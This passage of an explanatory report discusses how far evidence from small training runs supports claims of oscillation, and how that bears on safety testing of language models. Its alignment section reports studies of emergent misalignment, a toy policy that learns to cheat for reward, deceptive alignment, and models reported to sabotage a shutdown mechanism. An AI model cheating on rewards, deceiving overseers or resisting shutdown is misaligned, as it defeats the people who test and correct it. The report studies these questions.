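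| General | At least ten in each setup, or a proof that covers them all | About five cycles in each setup | The same rule in every setup | Changes of network, data, optimiser and scale, separately and together | As above, plus every setup tried, including those without the pattern |

Most experiments cannot meet the minimum for an asymptotic claim, but they can still support a lower limit on the decay time.

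To support the general claim, a report should include experiments that change factors in combination, because two factors may produce a pattern only together. Krishnamachari warns that experiments which change one factor at a time cannot detect such interactions. For example, Lobacheva and colleagues attributed the cycle they reported to batch normalisation combined with weight decay. A researcher who started with a network that had neither and added each one separately would probably have missed the cycle.

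### Reruns and replications

In this report, a rerun repeats an experiment with the same code and settings, and a replication is a new test of the same claim by other people or with an independent implementation. Terminology differs between papers. Pineau and colleagues call a result reproducible if it holds with the same data and code, robust if it holds with the same data and new code, and replicable if it holds with new data. Rewriting the training code and using the original data is therefore a test of robustness in their terms, but a replication in ours.

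A rerun with the same seeds shows whether the published material is complete and produces the published curves. Rounding can differ between machines, so the researcher should compare the quantity in the claim, such as the number of humps, rather than the loss at every step. A rerun with new seeds can reveal that the original runs were a lucky or selective sample.

Neither kind of rerun is likely to expose a mistake in the code. Suppose the invented script is meant to log the loss over the whole training set, but a bug makes each log entry use only one of 34 blocks of examples, taken in turn. The blocks go from easy to hard and back to easy. The script logs every 50 steps, so it returns to the first block after 1,700 steps, and the logged loss rises and falls once in that time. Runs with new seeds would show the same humps at the same steps. An independent implementation would probably not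 contain the bug, so the humps would disappear.

A quick test with the learning rate set to zero could also catch it. In a simple network without batch normalisation or random dropout, the loss over the whole training set must then stay constant, so any humps come from the script. This test applies Krishnamachari's recommendation to try simulators on cases with known answers, such as a queue with no arrivals, which should cause no delay.

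A failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed rerun. The original code or the new code may contain a mistake, or the two may differ in a detail that the report left out, such as the order of the updates in the game with payoff xy. Pineau and colleagues see value in reimplementing an algorithm from its description alone, but note that the original code makes checking much easier.

Raff tried to replicate 255 papers and succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who expected success may have been more willing to help, so the difference does not measure the effect of the help. Still, missing details are a plausible reason for some of the failures, and a failed replication is much more informative if the original report is complete.

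### The invented conclusion, rewritten

The invented write-up's conclusion that "training never converges" is much broader than its evidence supports. In three runs of one setup, the logged loss rose and fell about three times within 5,000 steps. This shows that such humps can occur, but is not yet enough to show that the loss oscillates.

The researcher then trained ten more networks on new seeds. Suppose the definition fixed beforehand required at least two humps, each with a rise and a fall of at least 0.1. The conclusion could now read:

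> In eight of ten new runs, the training loss of a two-layer network rose and fell by at least 0.1 at least twice within 5,000 steps of minibatch gradient descent at a constant learning rate. Such humps probably occur in about half or more of all runs of this setup (one-sided 95% lower limit of 49%). Minibatch noise may explain them. It is unknown whether they continue after step 5,000 or occur in other setups.

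The researcher could test whether the humps are an oscillation by training ten more networks for 2,000 steps and then branching each one into three runs: one unchanged, one with a new data order, and one with full batches. Each branch should last 8,500 steps, which is enough for five humps. The experiment takes 275,000 steps in total, equal to 55 of the original runs, although full-batch steps take more compute. If about eight of the ten networks show humps again, the researcher can use those eight to answer the question.

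If the branches point to the update rule as the cause, the researcher can write that training oscillates in this setup. If they point to minibatch noise, the right word is "fluctuates".

A claim that the oscillation persists requires longer runs. Extending the unchanged branches to 85,000 steps would cover fifty humps. If the hump heights scatter as little as in the earlier example with three humps, the 95% interval for the decay rate of one run would be about ±0.0005 per hump. An estimate of zero would then rule out exponential decay with a half-life shorter than about 1,400 humps. The researcher could report that the oscillation lasted for fifty humps without measurable decay, but would still need a proof or an exact repeat to claim that it never ends.

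Researchers need to test other setups before they can drop the words "in this setup" from a claim. Testing two network widths, two data sets and two optimisers gives eight combinations. With ten seeds per combination and 8,500 steps per run, this takes 680,000 steps, not counting any search for suitable learning rates. Even then, the claim should name the range of networks and data tested.

### The cost objection

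Such requirements could discourage small exploratory experiments. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, argues that the big ideas in machine learning, such as larger convolutional networks, attention and Adam, came from researchers' sense of what felt right, while committees concentrated on procedure. He also mocks the NeurIPS checklist for demanding details about the normal approximations behind error bars while leaving code optional.

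Adam supports Recht's argument, but it also shows why claims about convergence need separate scrutiny. Kingma and Ba published a very useful optimiser with a faulty proof that it converges. More seeds and better error bars would hardly have made the optimiser more useful, and they would not have repaired the proof. Researchers could adopt Adam because it worked in practice, but that did not establish that it converges.

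A weaker claim needs less evidence. Someone who notices three humps in the loss curve of one run can publish the curve, the log and the code the same day, without new runs or a criterion fixed in advance, as long as they claim only that the logged loss rose and fell three times. Even stronger claims can be quick to test on small networks. Picard trained a CIFAR-10 network in 30 seconds per run, and at that speed 59 runs take about half an hour.

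The objection still has some force, because filling in checklists certainly takes effort and may not bring any benefit. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the 2019 programme improved the quality of papers, and only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a submission. This is a reason to match the requirements to the claim instead of imposing the whole table on every paper.

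The weaker claim may also be hard to publish. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include a category for highly original ideas that are too broad for one paper to validate, but claims in that category still need strong support. A negative result must be more than an observation that an experiment did not turn out as hoped. The guidelines leave partly supported ideas to workshops. A researcher with one interesting curve can therefore share it easily at a workshop, but may still be tempted to write "never converges" to get it into the main conference.

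## How alignment research weighs such claims

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and much of it consists of testing trained models for bad behaviour. Each test examines one checkpoint, and the result also describes nearby checkpoints if the behaviour has settled. If the behaviour still rises and falls, a model that passes at step 10,000 might fail at step 11,000, and a developer who releases the best-scoring checkpoint may only have picked one where the bad behaviour was temporarily low. A claim that training never settles therefore affects how far people can trust safety tests, even if it comes from a few small runs.

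### Path dependence

A 2022 forum post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. It distinguishes how well the half-trained model predicts the finished one from how well one run predicts another with slightly different settings. The post leaves open whether a training process that is predictable in one of these ways tends to be unpredictable in the other.

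Separate training runs can match each other even when the model oscillates within each run. If every run follows the same cycle, a second run would show the same pattern at the same steps, but a single checkpoint would still misrepresent the model.

The post illustrates the danger of testing too early. Suppose training can end in one of two states, one associated with corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) and the other with deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while pursuing other goals). If the network stays in whichever state it enters first, a check halfway through predicts the final model. But a new component may appear late in training and replace both states. The earlier checks would then no longer apply, even if the model had looked corrigible in all of them.

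The paper takes no firm position on whether training has high or low path dependence. One reader pointed to induction heads, circuits that help language models continue repeated sequences, which form suddenly and at about the same point in training across models of many sizes. Another doubted that one answer holds for all training processes, and noted that low path dependence is harder to establish because two models would have to behave alike on practically all inputs.

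### A toy model of reinforcement learning

The research group Geodesic published a toy model in 2026 that shows how a model can vary both between runs and over time. A policy chooses among a few actions, and action i has a probability πᵢ proportional to e^(θᵢ). With learning rate η, reward rᵢ and average reward r̄, the average update is

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Suppose two actions earn a reward of 1 and a third earns nothing. The two rewarded actions have the same advantage over the average, but the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead grows. If their probabilities start at 20% and 10%, then for a small learning rate the equation gives about 92.5% and 6.5% when the policy succeeds 99% of the time. The ratio between them grows from 2:1 to about 14:1, even though both earn the same reward.

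Real training estimates the update from sampled actions. When Geodesic started both actions at the same probability, chance in the first few samples determined which one became dominant, so repeated runs ended with different behaviour. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the variation between runs.

A policy can also change late in training. In a second example, an honest strategy solves 80% of the tasks and a cheating strategy always gets the reward. If cheating is rare at the start, the policy learns the honest strategy first but eventually learns to cheat if training continues long enough. Once the policy has stopped failing outright and cheats with probability h, the log-odds of cheating rise by about 0.4ηh(1 − h) per step. At a learning rate of 0.1, the policy takes about 2,700 steps to go from cheating 1% of the time to 50%, and about 25,000 steps if it starts at 0.1%.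 In the second case, it still cheats only about 0.13% of the time after 5,000 steps, and most tests would miss it. The change happens only once, so it is a slow transient and not an oscillation, but it misleads a tester in the same way.

In a third example, two motives lead to the same actions during training but to different actions in new situations. Runs with different mixtures of these motives had indistinguishable training curves. Geodesic stresses that none of these examples proves that large language models behave the same way.

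### Emergent misalignment across seeds and checkpoints

Language models provide more direct evidence. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small data set. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning is called emergent misalignment.

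In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained each open model for 43 steps, or one pass through 5,400 code examples, and planned two seeds for each. Another language model then scored 720 sentence completions from each trained model on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. They measured the effect as the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code.

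| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion weights) | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

Six other models did not show the effect with either seed, and the twelfth has data for only one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore count two models with a consistent effect and three with an inconsistent one.

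The inconsistency may be smaller than it looks, because a significant result on one seed can be compatible with a non-significant result on another. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9. The difference between the seeds is 0.95, with a standard error of about 1.4, so there is no sign of a real difference between them. The strongest evidence of a difference is for Qwen3-30B-Base, where the gap is 0.66 with a standard error of up to about 0.4. Two seeds also give little information about how often the effect occurs. If both show it, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the share of runs with the effect is only 22%.

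For each of the seven model and seed combinations that became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein found the latest checkpoint at which the misalignment was not yet significant. By then, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long. The last safe checkpoint was step 24 for one seed of Qwen3-235B and step 12 for the other. A developer who applied the stopping point from one run to another could therefore stop 12 steps too late in a 43-step run.

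"Not yet significant" is also a weaker claim than "absent", because noise can mask a small effect. The conclusion also depends on the data. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared once the models had learned 39% of the task on average, and no checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task performance without misalignment. It is also unclear from 43 steps whether misalignment would keep growing, level off or decline with longer training.

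The way misalignment is measured can make it appear to change during training. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers under several settings of the judging model, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge still classed 5.9% of the coherent answers as misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the usual method also classed Qwen3-4B as misaligned after training on ordinary, benign data. A plot of misalignment over training therefore needs the same judge at every checkpoint and a control run on harmless data.

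### Cycles that the experimenter imposes

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, deliberately made a model alternate between good and bad behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, switching at about steps 700 and 1,400. They also ran the opposite order. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

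At first, the bad behaviour mostly disappeared within five steps (40 examples) of training on safe advice and hardly came back in the second risky phase, so a little safe training seemed to give lasting protection. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second risky phase made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the phenomenon is brittle.

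By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, calls emergent misalignment robust and introduces data sets that produce it more consistently. It also reports that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution than misalignment confined to the training topic. The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests, because an effect can appear reliably on many data sets even if the speed of its reversal depends on something as superficial as answer length.

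Behaviour that follows the data back and forth does not count as an oscillation here. For example, an experimenter might train a single weight x with loss ½(x − c)², switching c between 1 and −1 every 700 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, x covers more than 99.9% of the distance to its new target in each phase. It swings with a period of 1,400 steps while the switching continues, but converges once c stays fixed. The experimenter can identify such a cycle by switching half as often, which doubles its period, or by not switching at all, which ends it. An oscillation that arises under fixed training would continue without the switching, and its period would depend on settings such as the learning rate.

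Rao and colleagues also describe the drift of the trained weights within each phase as oscillatory, which would be a claim about fixed training. They measured the cosine between the direction from the current weights to those five steps earlier and the direction to those five steps later. This cosine is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it reverses completely. In every phase, the cosine had several peaks and troughs, which became larger in later phases.

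The measurement shows a path that is sometimes straighter and sometimes more crooked. The weights need not return to any earlier position, and even a series of independent random values has many peaks. Without a stated number of seeds or a comparison with noise, "oscillatory" only describes the plot. This objection does not undermine the paper's main use of the measurement, since the waves appeared whether the model was getting better or worse and so did not track its behaviour.

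#### The rebound effect

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied how quickly such changes reverse. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B towards one kind of behaviour and then towards its opposite, with three seeds that varied the order and selection of the data. Both the models trained to be safe and those trained to be misaligned returned rapidly to their original scores, regardless of how long the first stage had lasted.

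Their theory splits each change in the alignment score into a "driving force" from the training data and a "rebound force" from the model's current predictions. In its simplest form, the rebound force is

$$-s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2$$

where s is the probability of an aligned answer. The aᵢ are the probabilities of the possible next words given that the answer will be aligned, and the bᵢ are the same for misaligned answers. If every aligned answer continues with the same word, the sum of the aᵢ² is 1. If ten words are equally likely, it is 0.1. A model that has learned to be safe in only one narrow way should therefore lose its safety faster. In experiments with four safety data sets of increasing variety, models trained on the narrower ones did lose it faster.

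The models in these experiments went back because the experimenters changed the data, although the word "rebound" may suggest that they did so unprompted. Together, the two forces come from the difference between the data and the model's predictions, so they cancel when the predictions match the data. With fixed data, the rebound force slows the model's approach to the target but does not by itself produce a cycle.

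In a third stage, Huang and colleagues trained the models on the first stage's data again, starting from checkpoints with nearly the same alignment score. Models with a longer first stage relearned the old behaviour faster. Two checkpoints can therefore have the same score and still respond differently to further training, because the score measures only part of the model's state. Given what Rao and colleagues found, it would be worth checking whether answer length contributes to this difference. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale.

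#### Cyclic learning rates

Experimenters can also impose a cycle by varying the learning rate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026; not the Zhangs cited in earlier sections) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest such gap shrank as they evaluated more answers, as a gap caused by noise would. In this setup, misalignment seems to depend mainly on how well the model has fitted the data and much less on how it got there, which is some evidence of low path dependence, at least with respect to the schedule.

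### A forum exchange about loss spikes

Many claims about small networks first appear in forum posts, where readers can question them within days. *Minor interpretability exploration #1*, a hobby project, took the small network from a well-known grokking study, trained it on subtraction and multiplication as well as addition, and tried several activation functions. Its opening note called the work a small exploration and the results "low-stakes and likely correct".

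A reader noticed that the loss plots left out most epochs and asked for all 25,000. The new plots revealed very large spikes with one activation function, SiLU. The author thanked the reader and revised the post.

The reader then asked whether the author had rerun the experiment several times, to rule out a fluke of the initial weights. The author said yes, and that everything was "very consistent", but did not say how many runs there were, so readers cannot tell how rare an exception might be.

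The reader also noticed that the training loss kept rising after the spikes, and suggested a simpler optimiser or a lower learning rate. The author was using AdamW (Adam with weight decay) at a learning rate of 0.001. Several other optimisers failed to converge. In the loss curve for AdamW at a lower rate, the reader counted about 120 downward tails, compared with 14 in an earlier plot, and was surprised that a lower rate seemed to produce more spikes.

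The reader suggested that a low learning rate lets the network settle at the bottom of a narrow valley, where the gradient almost vanishes. Because Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, even a tiny gradient can then cause a full-sized step. If so, a higher rate should remove the spikes. The author tried 0.005, and training converged faster and without spikes. It also converged at 0.0008, but not at 0.0005. Plain gradient descent failed at several rates between 0.01 and 0.00001. Dividing the learning rate by 1.0001 whenever the training error rose gave a messy curve that trended downward, and dividing it by 2 removed the spikes.

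The author thought this proved the explanation. It is good evidence against simple overshooting, which larger steps should have made worse. But the learning rate also changes the speed of training and of weight decay, so other explanations remain possible. The failures to converge are also hard to interpret, because a run at 0.0005 might have converged after more epochs.

A sharper test would keep the learning rate fixed and, from a checkpoint shortly before a spike, raise the small constant that Adam adds to the number it divides by. A larger constant stops tiny gradients from causing full-sized steps, so if the explanation is right, this change should prevent the spike.

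Even so, the thread considerably improved the original claim and took very little effort. The reader's requests about the logging interval, reruns, the optimiser and the learning rate each uncovered hidden data or narrowed the possible causes.

### From a small network to a large language model

Suppose the invented researcher wants to argue that safety tests of large language models are unreliable because a two-layer network oscillates. The argument needs six premises:

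1. The small network really oscillates, so the curve is not a product of noise or faulty logging.
2. This happens in most runs of that setup.
3. A particular mechanism causes it.
4. The same mechanism operates in the large model, with its own data, optimiser, schedule and batch size.
5. It has a noticeable effect there before training ends.
6. It affects the behaviour that people test for, and not only the loss.

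If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 26%. At 90% each, the chance is 53%.

Tests on the small network can support the first three premises, but the fourth needs evidence from larger models, which more seeds or longer runs of the same network can't provide. The best evidence would be a measurement of the mechanism itself, followed by an intervention. Defazio's weight-decay experiment came close to this in a language model with 120 million weights. A proof would also be enough if the large model meets its assumptions.

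A trend across model sizes is weaker but still useful, especially if it correctly predicts the next size up. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, developed training methods against bad behaviour on small language models and found that the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging for increases of that size, but going from 10,000 weights to 10 billion takes about nine such increases.

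An effect can also grow with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found the consistent effect only in models with more than 200 billion weights, and its size correlated with the number of weights (0.67). They caution that they had only 13 models and that the two largest, or differences between model families, may drive the result. Still, an experimenter who tested only their smaller models would have missed the effect. Rao and colleagues' 14-billion-weight model, trained on financial advice, also showed the effect, which suggests that the data can matter as much as the size.

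The fifth premise depends on the length and schedule of the large run. The cycle caused by batch normalisation and weight decay took hundreds of epochs, whereas a large language model often sees most of its training text only once or a few times. Many large runs also lower the learning rate towards the end, which can suppress oscillations just before the developer tests the final model.

The sixth premise is easy to overlook. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code, progress on the training task had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the score on their alignment test, so nobody could have inferred the behaviour from the task curve. Even measuring behaviour directly may not be enough. Much of the movement in the Llama 3B "neutrality" curve, for example, could be evaluation error.

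Small networks are still good for generating ideas. In an article on reverse-engineering a tiny network that groks, the Google research group PAIR writes that such work builds intuition, although it is not yet clear how to apply the techniques to the largest models.

### How far one curve should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a single result should count. All the numbers here are invented. Before seeing any data, a reader gives a 20% probability to the claim that the training of a certain small network oscillates. A curve with three humps would appear with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. After seeing the curve, the reader should believe the claim with probability

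$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3}=\frac{0.18}{0.42}\approx 43\%$$

Now suppose the reader learns that the researcher probably trained several networks and showed the most striking curve. Such selective reporting makes humps likely even if the claim is false. If it raises 0.3 to 0.7, the result is

$$\frac{0.18}{0.18+0.8\times0.7}=\frac{0.18}{0.74}\approx 24\%$$

The curve is the same, but it now moves the reader by only 4 percentage points instead of 23. (Selection would also raise the 0.9. Even if it became 1, the result would be 26%.)

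More runs help only if they would turn out differently under the competing explanation. Suppose the claim starts with a 20% probability of being true, and eight of ten new, unselected runs show humps. If each run independently has a 90% chance of showing humps under the claim and a 30% chance otherwise, this result is about 134 times as likely under the claim, and the probability rises to 97%. But if slow minibatch noise gives each run an 80% chance of showing humps, the result is more likely under noise than under the claim, and the probability falls from 20% to 14%.

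An intervention can provide more evidence than many such runs. Suppose the humps would persist after a switch to full batches with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. If they do persist, a reader who initially gave the claim a 24% probability should raise it to about 72%.

### Early warnings and strict standards

A result that leaves a claim at 24% probability is weak, and alignment researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to publish it. The case for sharing it rests on the harm that staying silent could do. Suppose that testing several checkpoints instead of one takes 1 unit of effort and would prevent a loss equivalent to 20 units if behaviour really does keep changing. The extra tests are then worth running at any probability above 5%. Publishing before the claim is certain lets others add these tests sooner and also find mistakes sooner, as they did in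 the forum exchange.

However, weak evidence can spread faster than its caveats. Gupta and colleagues argue that overinterpreted results can lead researchers to solve the wrong problems, produce poor policy and damage the credibility of AI safety research. They describe a similar argument in "Lessons from a Chimp" (Summerfield et al., 2025), which compares studies of AI scheming (a model's hidden pursuit of its own goals) with 1970s research on whether apes can learn language. According to the paper, both fields relied on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and used mental terms without justification.

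In work on training dynamics, Rao and colleagues found larger gradients on risky advice and suggested that the model may resist misalignment. But the safe answers in their original data were longer, and averaging over more words makes a gradient less noisy. If those runs used the original data, length rather than resistance may explain part of the difference.

One reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that an anecdote can be enough to show that a behaviour occurs, such as a model threatening people after training on insecure code. Claims about how often the behaviour occurs or what the model intends need stricter standards. Gupta and colleagues similarly ask for different evidence for claims about behaviour, its effects and its causes. They do not want a single standard for all papers or a way of keeping work out.

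Another reply is that strict standards slow the response to a real danger when time is short. But Gupta and colleagues expect good methods to speed it up, because researchers who have agreed on methods in advance can produce solid evidence soon after a warning sign.

Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut them down, even when told to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then traced much of this shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Early publication made this correction possible, but readers who saw only the original report may still believe that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

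Researchers would disagree much less if they separated the question of which precautions to take from the question of whether training converges. At a probability of 24%, testing more checkpoints is sensible. A precaution that uses 10 units of resources to prevent the same loss of 20 needs a probability above 50%, so the single curve does not justify it. A researcher who publishes the curve can therefore say which small precaution it supports without asserting that training never converges.

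### Automated researchers

Some evidence that was too expensive to collect is becoming cheap. Chen and colleagues had AI agents based on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 propose, program and test training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the graphics processor, while the study's human researchers received $150 an hour. At such prices, a team could almost routinely commission an independent implementation of a small experiment, or a hundred runs with new seeds.

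The same agents make it easy to search for a striking result. Chen and colleagues note that the best of roughly 150 scored methods looks better than it is, because the highest score benefits from luck. If all 150 were equally good and the scores had normally distributed noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. An agent that tests 150 setups for oscillation could likewise write a convincing report on any of its false positives.

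Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper on its method before training, and the system froze that paper before any result came in. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code. The agents never saw one of the benchmarks. The team used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then ran a further test that had played no part in the choice. An automated study of oscillation could use the same safeguards.

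Freezing the write-up does not make replications independent. The agents shared a forum and could extend one another's code, which saves time but also passes on mistakes. Even an agent that works only from the written description may repeat a mistake if it runs on the same language model that wrote the original code.
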